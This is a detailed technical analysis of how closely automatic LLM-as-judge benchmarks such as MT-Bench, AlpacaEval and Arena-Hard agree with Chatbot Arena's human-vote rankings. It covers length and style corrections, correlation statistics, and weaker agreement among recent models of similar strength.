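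Agreement between humans is a sensible standard for a judge, because no judge can match every vote when the voters disagree. But the 80% figure measures agreement on individual verdicts. Zheng and colleagues also compared six models' win rates under human and automatic judges, and found signs that the automatic judges rated some models consistently higher or lower than humans did. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. The researchers thought they had too little data to call this self-preference, since the judges also favoured some other models and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

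When LMSYS introduced Arena-Hard in April 2024, it reported a Spearman correlation of 0.91 between MT-Bench's and the Arena's rankings of 20 models.

### AlpacaEval against crowd workers

AlpacaEval's first validation used human votes from AlpacaFarm, an earlier Stanford project, rather than from the Arena. AlpacaFarm had paid 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare answers. The votes covered about 650 instructions, with four votes each, or roughly 2,500 in total.

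According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the team measured agreement by setting aside one of the four human votes on each instruction and checking whether it matched the majority of the other three. Averaged over all votes and instructions, it matched 65.7% of the time. When the team replaced the fourth person with GPT-4, GPT-4 matched the majority 69.2% of the time. GPT-4 cost about $14 per 1,000 comparisons, compared with $300 for the crowd workers.

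GPT-4 therefore predicted the majority slightly better than a typical crowd worker did, but that doesn't mean its preferences were closer to the majority's than a person's are. GPT-4 was more consistent: a single vote differed from the usual vote of the same kind of judge 34.3% of the time for humans and 14.6% for GPT-4. GPT-4's most frequent choice still differed from the humans' most frequent choice on 28.4% of the instructions. Pooling votes from more people would reduce the human error, but asking GPT-4 more often would do little to reduce that 28.4%.

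In the same table, a rule that always picks the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4 and 65.7% for a person. GPT-4's score is less impressive when a rule based only on length comes this close. The developers suspected that the rule did well because of how they had collected the votes, since their crowd workers seemed to favour long answers and lists over factual accuracy.

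The rule did far worse at ranking models. Its Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4. The table has another example of how loosely the two kinds of agreement are connected. GPT-4 with different instructions, written by LMSYS, matched the majority only 65.3% of the time but reached a Spearman correlation of 0.98.

These correlations cover only nine models. With nine models and no ties, Spearman's formula becomes 1 − Σd²/120. Swapping one pair of neighbouring models makes Σd² equal to 2 and gives 0.98, and swapping two pairs gives 0.97. The correlations for the two sets of instructions therefore differ by only one swapped pair. AlpacaEval's developers call the correlation "not very reliable" and advise against using it as the main criterion for choosing a judge.

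A larger check used AlpacaFarm's crowd workers, who had compared answers from 22 models with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that was AlpacaEval's baseline at the time. The models' win rates in these roughly 18,000 annotations had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with their win rates when GPT-4 was the judge. This is better evidence than the nine-model comparison, but the AlpacaFarm team had trained 15 of the 22 models itself.

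All of this concerns the first version of AlpacaEval. In January 2024, version 2.0 replaced both the anchor and the judge with GPT-4 Turbo and had the judge answer with a single token. The documentation's table of judges has no row under the new judge's name, but it lists another GPT-4 Turbo judge twice with different figures. The second row shows a much faster and somewhat cheaper judge, as a single-token judge would be, so it probably describes the judge of version 2.0. If so, the new judge matched the human majority 65.7% of the time, as often as a person did, and its Spearman correlation was 0.78. The lower correlation could be bad luck, since it is based on only nine models, but the 0.97 still shouldn't be quoted for version 2.0.

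### AlpacaEval against the Arena

In the usually cited test of AlpacaEval 2.0, Dubois and colleagues compared its rankings with the Arena's for the 38 models on both leaderboards in March 2024. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate (AlpacaEval's documentation gives 0.93 in some places and 0.94 in another). Their correction for answer length raised it to 0.98.

This was a more demanding test than the one with crowd workers, because the Stanford team hadn't collected the votes, the voters had asked their own questions, and there were four times as many models. The result still depended on which models were compared. A few weeks later, LMSYS compared the length-controlled version with the Arena on 20 models and got 0.91, compared with 0.98 for Dubois and colleagues. LMSYS used the top 20 models that appeared on both leaderboards, so most of the others among the 38 were presumably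 weaker. It also counted only votes on English prompts. The lower figure is about what one would expect after removing the weaker half of a list, so it doesn't imply that either team made a mistake.

### Arena-Hard in April 2024

When LMSYS announced Arena-Hard, it compared all three benchmarks against the Arena's English ranking of 13 April 2024, using the same 20 models. Arena-Hard's judge was GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview).

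| | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence agreement with the Arena | 89.1% | 81.2% | 26.1% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.913 |

The Spearman correlations are close, and 20 models are probably too few to show that any of the three benchmarks is better. But MT-Bench has much lower confidence agreement than the other two.

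LMSYS writes in the text of its announcement that MT-Bench's agreement drops from 91.3% to 22.6% once confidence intervals are taken into account, but the table has 26.1%. The table is probably right, because 22.6% is MT-Bench's separability, which someone seems to have copied from the wrong row. Arena's copy of the post still has 22.6%, and the later paper by Li and colleagues repeats it in the text, next to a table with 26.6%.

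Whichever figure is used, MT-Bench's low agreement comes mostly from pairs it couldn't separate, not pairs it ranked wrongly. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the 190 model pairs (43), and the Arena separated 85.8% (163). LMSYS counted agreement over the pairs that the Arena separated, so MT-Bench could have scored at most 43/163, or 26.4%, by putting all 43 of its pairs in the right order. The reported 26.1% is very close to that limit, so MT-Bench put almost none of those 43 pairs in the wrong order.

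Part of the reason is Arena-Hard's size. If single prompts were equally informative on both benchmarks, its 500 prompts would give confidence intervals about 2.5 times (the square root of 500/80) narrower than MT-Bench's 80 questions. Better prompts and comparison with an anchor may explain the rest, but the table doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

Arena-Hard's score of 89.1% on 163 pairs means that the number of pairs on which it confidently agreed with the Arena, minus the number on which it confidently disagreed, is about 145. The two numbers can't add up to more than 163, so Arena-Hard confidently reversed at most nine pairs. The rest of the shortfall from 100% comes from pairs it couldn't separate.

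Li and colleagues later published slightly different figures for the same models, judge and Arena ranking date, with a confidence agreement of 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 82.5% for AlpacaEval. They also report Kendall's tau, which was 0.80 for Arena-Hard, 0.779 for AlpacaEval and 0.642 for MT-Bench. This means that, of the 190 pairs of models, Arena-Hard put 19 in a different order from the Arena, AlpacaEval 21 and MT-Bench 34.

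Arena-Hard had a Brier score of 0.07, MT-Bench 0.09 and AlpacaEval 0.11 (lower is better). MT-Bench scored better than AlpacaEval despite getting more pairs wrong, because its forecasts were seldom confident, and the Brier score penalizes unconfident errors less. LMSYS's plot of the forecasts shows that AlpacaEval ranked more pairs confidently but wrongly than Arena-Hard did. Arena-Hard also scored slightly better than LMSYS's forecast from 20,000 human votes (0.08), but a difference of 0.01 over 190 overlapping pairs could easily be due to chance.

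### What the 98.6% measures

In the abstract of their 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Li and colleagues write that Arena-Hard "achieves 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings". The announcement had reported 89.1%. The two figures differ mainly because Arena-Hard was compared with a different human ranking, and also because the measure changed. The 500 prompts, the judge and the 20 models were the same.

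The number 98.6% appears in two of the paper's comparisons. For both, the researchers replaced the ranking from all English votes with the Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, which uses only votes on more difficult questions. When they made no adjustment for style, confidence agreement was 98.6% and the Spearman correlation was 0.967. When they applied style control to both the human votes and Arena-Hard's verdicts, confidence agreement and the Spearman correlation were both 98.6%. The "98.6% correlation" in the abstract must refer to this second comparison.

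The steps between the two headline figures look like this. GPT-4 Turbo is the judge throughout, and the last column follows from Kendall's tau.

| Arena ranking used as reference | Arena-Hard's own scores | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Pairs in the wrong order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English votes | Unadjusted | 90.9% | 0.932 | 19 |
| Hard English prompts | Unadjusted | 98.6% | 0.967 | 12 |
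| Hard English prompts with style control | Unadjusted | 94.4% | 0.949 | 14 |
| Hard English prompts with style control | Style control | 98.6% | 0.986 | 6 |

Changing the reference to hard prompts accounts for the entire rise in confidence agreement and removes seven of the 19 wrong pairs. Controlling for style in both the benchmark and the human votes removes another six. Controlling for style only in the human votes makes the match slightly worse than adjusting neither, which makes sense because the benchmark still rewards a style that the reference no longer rewards.

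Li and colleagues argue that the hard-prompts ranking is the fairer comparison because Arena-Hard also consists of difficult questions. That is a good argument for testing whether a language model can stand in for human voters on such questions, but a weaker one for predicting a model's place on the overall leaderboard, which also counts visitors' easy questions. The relevant results from these tests for predicting overall rank are 89.1% or 90.9% agreement, or a Spearman correlation of about 0.93 to 0.94.

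Whether length-controlled AlpacaEval or MT-Bench agrees more closely with the Arena also depends on which Arena ranking is used. Against the ranking from all English votes, AlpacaEval got 21 pairs wrong and MT-Bench got 34 wrong. Against the style-controlled ranking for hard prompts, AlpacaEval got 28 wrong and MT-Bench got 21 wrong.

### How independent were the tests?

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench and the Arena in the same paper, and five of the Arena-Hard paper's eight authors had also written the paper that describes the Arena. The Stanford team behind AlpacaEval was not involved in the Arena, so its 0.94 is the only one of the original figures for agreement with the Arena that comes from outside the Arena's team.

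The overlap doesn't make the results wrong. LMSYS published the prompts, the list of models and a notebook with the statistics, so others could check the calculation. But the Arena's operators also decide how to divide up its votes. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with at least three versions of the human ranking and reported the highest correlation in the abstract.

LMSYS also tried two judges for Arena-Hard. Confidence agreement was 89.1% with GPT-4 Turbo, which became the default, and 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus. AlpacaEval's developers tested many combinations of model and instructions against the crowd workers' votes and recommended one of the best. This is a reasonable way to choose a judge, but a team that picks the best judge on a set of models and then reports its agreement on the same models will get a figure somewhat too high. A fresh set of models would have been a better test.

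Arena-Hard's prompts come from the same people who vote in the Arena, but there is evidence that this alone doesn't explain how well it predicts their votes. Li and colleagues also tested two random samples of 500 Arena prompts. The samples' Spearman correlations with the Arena were only 0.65 and 0.73, compared with 0.95 for Arena-Hard in the same test.

The researchers also ran their pipeline on 150,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT that is unrelated to the Arena. The resulting benchmark of 250 prompts reached a Spearman correlation of 0.915 and a confidence agreement of 88.6%, while 250 random WildChat prompts reached 0.455 and 36.4%. So the filter seems to matter much more than the source of the prompts. MT-Bench's handwritten questions and AlpacaEval's instructions, which come from several older datasets, also reached 0.91 without Arena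 prompts.

The small number of models is a harder objection to answer. Nine, 20 or 38 models are few for a correlation, and the 20 in LMSYS's comparison were unusually easy to tell apart. Arena-Hard separated all but 24 of the 190 pairs, but it separated none of the 15 pairs among the six models that scored from 22.8 (Claude 2.1) to 24.8 (a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo). The high separability is largely due to the other 14 models, the best of which scored 82.6 and the second best 60.4. LMSYS expected developers to use Arena-Hard to compare successive versions of a model during training, and the scores of such versions may well be closer together than those of the six models.

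## Does correcting for length and style improve the prediction?

A judge that favors long answers will rank wordy models too high, and adding prompts to the benchmark won't fix that. This effect was large on AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues tested six models with the standard prompt, then changed only one sentence of the instructions, telling each model either to "answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table gives the win rates before and after their correction for length.

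| Model | Concise (raw → corrected) | Standard (raw → corrected) | Verbose (raw → corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the anchor) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
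| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons against its own standard answers when it wrote at length, and 22.9% when it wrote briefly. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 both scored about 16 with the standard prompt. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its score to 24.4, so a developer could have made it appear well ahead of GPT-4 by changing the prompt.

The correction shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and nearly removes Mixtral's, but GPT-4's only falls from 13.8 points to 12.2. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range rises slightly, but its win rates roughly double after correction, so the range is smaller relative to them. Dubois and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the win rate, falls from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining difference may be justified, since a very short answer can leave out something the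 reader wanted.

### How the length correction works

To estimate the win rate at equal length, the researchers don't rewrite any answers. Instead, they fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's existing verdicts:

q = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m,b · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Here q is the predicted probability that the judge prefers model m's answer to anchor b's on instruction x. The function logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) also turns Bradley-Terry scores into probabilities. ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the anchor's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.

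The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the general difference in strength between the two models.

The second term is the effect of length. Dividing by s puts the length difference on a common scale, and the tanh function makes the effect level off. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995, so an answer that is already much longer gains almost nothing from further padding. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on length.

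The third term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. γ_x is high when the anchor tends to do badly on instruction x, and ψ measures how closely a model's results follow that pattern. Including this term makes the other estimates more precise, because the regression doesn't treat the effect of a hard instruction as random noise.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the new predictions over all instructions:

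length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that θ_m − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 0.8, s is 800 characters and ψ_m − ψ_b is 0.5. On one instruction, with γ = 0.2, the model writes 2,800 characters and the anchor 2,000. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61 and the instruction term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Adding these to −0.4 gives 0.31, which corresponds to a 58% chance that the model wins. Removing the length term lowers the sum to −0.30 and the chance to 43%. On a second instruction, with γ = −0.6, both answers have the same length, so the length term is zero. The sum is −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7, which gives a 33% chance with or without the correction. Averaged over the two instructions, the correction lowers the win rate from 45% to 38%.

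The regression preserves two useful properties of the raw win rate. The anchor still scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models still turns a 30% win rate into 70%. The fitted coefficients also give an estimate of the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, so the researchers could predict the whole leaderboard for a different anchor.

The regression is fit in two stages. The first stage uses all the models together to estimate γ for each of the 805 instructions. The second keeps those values fixed and estimates θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

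Because φ is estimated from the verdicts on each model separately, the regression can learn it only from instructions where the model's answer was longer or shorter than usual relative to the anchor's. If the model wins more often where it writes more, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. But a model may also write more on subjects where its answers are better, and the instruction term accounts for this only when the anchor does unusually well or badly on those subjects. For some models, the correction therefore probably removes a little credit for real quality along with the credit for padding.

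### Cheating the correction, and simpler alternatives

A developer could exploit the correction by cutting most answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the anchor's and about as long. The truncated answers would lose and the intact ones would win, so a naive regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%.

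They defend against this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards. With the penalty, the doctored answers scored 12.2, still more than three times the raw figure. They call the corrected metric robust, but a program that returns the same short text for every question can also gain from the correction.

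The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones that AlpacaEval users had suggested. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the anchor's and its win rate on instructions where its answer is shorter.

| Metric | Points gained by truncating answers | Variation across the three prompts | Spearman correlation with the Arena |
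|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

The length-balanced version is easy to cheat because one of its two groups can be tiny. If a model gives only a few full-length answers and they are all excellent, those few answers make up half the score.

### What the rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is worth

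For the 38 models that both correlations cover, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a typical error of nearly four places (the square root of the average squared difference in rank), and 0.98 to about two. That improvement would be useful, but it is not certain. Dubois and colleagues compared the two correlations using a bootstrap and got a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value was 0.06 for the comparison with MT-Bench, which had 34 models in common with the Arena.

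They also tried several corrections on the same models and the same Arena ranking, so the best correction's correlation of 0.98 may be slightly too high. But all three corrections in the table raised the correlation, and the experiment with the prompts makes it easy to believe that the uncorrected scores strongly favour wordy models.

The changes on the leaderboard support this. Before the correction, a Mistral model fine-tuned by the company Snorkel had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. The Snorkel model submitted the best of 16 attempts at each answer, and its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus had 40.4% and the Snorkel model 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were even shorter than Claude's, rose 20 places. The models that lost the most were mostly open-weight models trained on preference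 data. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the suspicion that some developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, perhaps just by choosing whichever version scored best on AlpacaEval.

Removing the benchmark's length preference improved its predictions even though Arena voters also like long answers and the Arena didn't adjust for that in March 2024. This is probably because GPT-4 Turbo's preference was much stronger than the voters', or at least easier to exploit. AlpacaEval's developers at first didn't correct for length because the human judgements in their data had a similar bias. They changed their minds once models began to gain from it in ways that human voters would probably not have rewarded. For predicting unadjusted votes alone, the best correction would remove only the excess over the voters' own preference, whereas setting the length term to zero removes the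 whole preference.

### The Arena's own style control

In August 2024 the Arena's operators applied the same idea to human votes. Their announcement, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, starts from a puzzle that many users had raised: why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They added four features of style to the Bradley-Terry model, namely the number of tokens in the answer and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. (Markdown is the simple markup that chat sites display as formatted text.) The chance that A beats B becomes

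P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄ )

where β_A and β_B are the models' scores, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each c is the weight of that feature. The fit estimates the scores and the weights together. The leaderboard then ranks the models by β alone, so the style terms have no direct part in the ranking.

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total, then puts the result on a common scale. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020 = 0.02). Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, which estimates a separate effect of length for every model, LMSYS's uses a single set of weights for all models.

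Length had by far the largest weight in LMSYS's model, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A lead of one standard deviation in length would turn an even match into a 56% chance of winning, or about 43 points on the Arena's scale. The same lead in lists would add about five points. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists, so the weight for lists included some of the effect of length.

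Before the adjustment, five models shared sixth place on the overall leaderboard. Afterwards they were up to 14 places apart.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

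When LMSYS corrected the Arena rankings for length and style, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and a version of GPT-4o stayed first. In their tables, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and went from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS write that it rose substantially.

LMSYS calls the analysis observational because it compared votes on answers that already differed in many ways, rather than showing voters the same answer in a long and a short version. A factor the regression leaves out may affect both length and quality. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains each step is longer and also more likely to be good. If voters reward the explanation, the regression may attribute their preference to length, and the adjustment then lowers the scores of models that explain their steps. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

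LMArena's April 2025 follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and tone to the regression, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After controlling for length, formatting and emoji, the weights for tone were small (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, against 0.238 for length), and the weight for emoji was practically zero. With these corrections, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena again warns that the data are observational, and that cheerful answers may also be better ones.

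### Which Arena ranking does a benchmark predict?

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard and is now the default for text. The tracking site LLM Reference labels the text ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view". The change seems to have come between April and August 2025. In the April post on sentiment, the "overall" and "style control" rankings are still separate. In a *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for 26 August 2025, Arena then announced that the web search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, an exception that makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere. Arena made the exception because style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so style weights from one setting may not apply in another.

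The default ranking has since moved further from a plain count of votes. In May 2026, Arena began to include votes from one-to-one chats that the site converts into battles partway through. The operators found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns, so they added a term for each preference to the regression.

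Arena-Hard v2.0 is the automatic benchmark closest to this default because it also applies style control to its verdicts. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts for length but not formatting. MT-Bench and the original Arena-Hard v0.1 scores adjust for neither.

The same benchmark can match one Arena ranking and contradict the other, depending on whether the ranking uses style control. On hard prompts in August 2024, GPT-4o mini ranked fourth and Claude 3 Opus 14th without style control, but Claude 3 Opus ranked seventh and GPT-4o mini 11th with it. A benchmark that placed Claude 3 Opus above GPT-4o mini would have seriously misordered the two models by the first ranking but ordered them correctly by the second. Style control also affects agreement across a whole leaderboard. Arena-Hard v0.1 had its highest rank correlation with the hard-prompt votes when Li and colleagues applied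 style control to both the benchmark and the votes, and its lowest when they applied it only to the votes.

Correlations measured before Chatbot Arena changed its default ranking, including AlpacaEval's 0.98, describe agreement with a ranking that most visitors to the site no longer see. Style-controlled benchmarks probably predict the new default ranking better, and unadjusted ones worse, but the old correlations don't show by how much.

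The unadjusted ranking is the better guide to which model people will vote for, because voters see the headers and the extra paragraphs. The adjusted ranking estimates which model they would prefer if the answers had equal length and similar formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard of human votes that, like the Arena, controls for length and Markdown, and also controls for loading time. An automatic judge receives only the finished text, not how long it took to appear, so adjusting the human votes for loading time should make them easier to predict.

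### Do judges reward style over substance?

Length and formatting are easy to count, but a judge could also favour a confident tone or an air of thoroughness, which no current correction covers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) looked for such preferences in the first version of Arena-Hard. The models studied were mostly variants of Llama 3 8B that different teams had trained to follow instructions, along with several GPT models and OPT-125M, a very small, old model.

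One experiment changed the judge's instructions so that it gave separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as an overall preference. The experiment then measured how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaging over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Criterion | Spearman correlation with the overall score |
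|---|---|
| Style | 1.00 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.91 |
| Safety | 0.83 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 |

The table doesn't quite establish Feuer and colleagues' conclusion that the judges' verdicts depend mainly on style and completeness. Correctness also reaches 0.91, as one would expect when the models range from OPT-125M to GPT-4 and the better ones are better at nearly everything. Each judge also gave all its preferences in the same reply, so its preference on "style", the vaguest of the five headings, may just repeat its overall preference. The low figure for conciseness is more informative, because it means the judges identified which answers were concise and gave them little credit for it.

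A second experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers made several versions of their best model's answers, each damaged in one particular way, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. For the "wrong" version, they changed one important fact in each answer, such as turning "always" into "never". For the others, GPT-4o mini rewrote the answers without changing any factual claims.

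| Change to every answer | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

These are percentages of the original score, so a model that started at 40 would drop to about 35 if every answer contained an error and to below 2 if the tone were sarcastic. That is a bad result for a benchmark that people use as a general measure of quality.

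It is less clear that the judge gave little weight to the errors, because it may not have detected them. GPT-4o mini is a small model, which the researchers chose to save money, and even GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in most of Zheng and colleagues' mathematics trials. The treatments also differ in size, since one wrong fact leaves the rest of an answer intact while a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence. There was also no human comparison, and Arena voters might well miss a changed fact too, especially when they ask about something they don't know.

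People care about style as well as content, partly because a well-organised answer is easier to use, so a judge meant to predict human votes should take style into account. Arena voters do favour longer and friendlier answers, but they seem far more tolerant of a rude tone than GPT-4o mini was. In LMArena's analysis, answers with a very negative tone, a class that includes sarcasm, won 54% of their battles against neutral answers and 40% against positive ones. The comparison is loose, because some of those users may have asked for sarcasm or posed a silly question, whereas Feuer and colleagues made every answer obnoxious. But it suggests that a judge can favour the same styles as people and still exaggerate how much they matter, as GPT-4 Turbo apparently did with length.

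The reply also doesn't justify reading a high score as a sign of accuracy or safety. Feuer and colleagues accept that Arena-Hard tracks human preference. For eight leading models, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the Arena's. Its correlations with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have checkable answers, were only 0.51 and 0.40. The Arena's own scores correlated somewhat better with these tests, at 0.65 and 0.68. Eight models are very few, but the pattern suggests that the judge agrees less with the checkable tests than the voters do.

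Training can raise a model's Arena-Hard score far more than its scores on tests with known answers. Feuer and colleagues assembled 19 such tests and applied them to models before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One Llama 3 8B variant, Magpie, went from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard. Its score for world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8, while instruction following rose from 36.6 to 38.5 (within the margin of error) and safety from 43.9 to 48.9. The trained model ranked above a version of GPT-4, which the researchers attribute to long, didactic and blandly polite answers. Style control would probably have removed some of the Arena-Hard gain because it adjusts for length, but it doesn't adjust for a didactic manner or factual errors.

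## Does the agreement hold among recent models of similar strength?

The agreement holds only partly among recent models of similar strength. The correlations of 0.94 and above date from 2024 and come from lists that mixed GPT-4 with much weaker models. On lists of models from 2025 that are closer in strength, automatic judges typically put between a sixth and a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with a tenth for Arena-Hard in 2024. They can still estimate roughly where a new model belongs on the Arena's scale, but the error is often larger than the gap between neighbouring models.

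### Close pairs among the models of 2024

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 models with 12 judges, using the prompts of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and compared the results with the Arena's leaderboard of 30 July 2024. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to Vicuna-33B, and the best judges' rankings of the whole list agreed closely with the Arena's. When GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair of models on Arena-Hard's prompts, the Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.94 and Kendall's tau was 0.84.

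The researchers then calculated tau only over pairs of models whose Arena scores differed by less than a threshold, which they lowered in steps. They excluded pairs with overlapping Arena confidence intervals, so the remaining errors involve pairs that voters had clearly separated.

Agreement fell sharply for almost every judge when the models were close in strength. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau fell by 0.25, from about 0.75 over all pairs to about 0.5 for models about 40 Arena points apart. A tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 87.5% at 0.75 and 50% by chance.

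A gap of 40 points is large enough that the better model wins 56% of the votes. Gao and colleagues compare this gap to the one between Qwen1.5-72B and an early GPT-4. The size of the drop in agreement is uncertain, because 18 models make only 153 pairs and few of those are within 40 points.

### Twenty models from a 2025 Arena release

The models in that study are now old. Lushtaku and colleagues tested judges on an Arena release of about 140,000 battles from 2025, which contains only recent, strong models. They took the 20 models with the most battles and sampled English prompts, apparently 100 for each model, or 2,000 battles in all. Each judge evaluated these battles, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the human one.

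| Judge | Kappa | Spearman correlation (95% interval) | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 | 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92) | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.12 | 0.75 (0.41 to 0.93) | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 | 0.75 (0.39 to 0.91) | $0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 (0.37 to 0.91) | $0.47 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.17 | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.91) | $0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.15 | 0.69 (0.29 to 0.92) | $4.16 |
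| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.14 | 0.67 (0.28 to 0.87) | $4.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash with Arena-Hard's instructions | 0.16 | 0.75 (0.41 to 0.93) | $1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano with AlpacaEval's instructions | 0.11 | 0.73 (0.37 to 0.91) | $0.38 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 0.08 | 0.48 (0.03 to 0.80) | $0.74 |

Skywork-Critic, which its developers trained specifically to judge, did worst on both measures. The others are general models given written instructions. The Spearman intervals all overlap heavily, so they don't support a ranking by that measure. In the Qwen3.5 series, for example, kappa rises with model size, but the smallest of the three models has the highest Spearman correlation, probably by luck.

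But all of these correlations are well below the 0.94 that LMSYS reported for Arena-Hard with the same number of models. The gap isn't due to JudgeArena's own instructions, since the original instructions of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval gave much the same results.

Lushtaku and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the choice of models, which are stronger and much closer in strength than those in the original validations. A second paper by two of the same researchers, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), provides good evidence for this. It used the same Arena release but kept 52 models instead of 20. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.93 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, and from 0.67 to 0.92 with Qwen3.5-27B. Six of the paper's seven judges had correlations between 0.90 and 0.95, and the seventh, Llama-3.3-70B, had 0.75.

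The judges were hardly better at single verdicts, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.19 compared with 0.13 and 0.14 in JudgeArena. The longer list was probably just easier to rank.

The number of battles may also matter. In JudgeArena, each model appears in 100 to 200 battles, depending on whether its opponents also belong to the 20. For a model that wins about half its battles, sampling alone gives its rating a standard error of 25 to 35 Arena points. Kargi and Salinas had each judge decide roughly 25,000 battles, which makes that error much smaller. Some of the shortfall in JudgeArena would therefore disappear with more battles, though the comparison can't show how much.

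### Do the recent studies agree?

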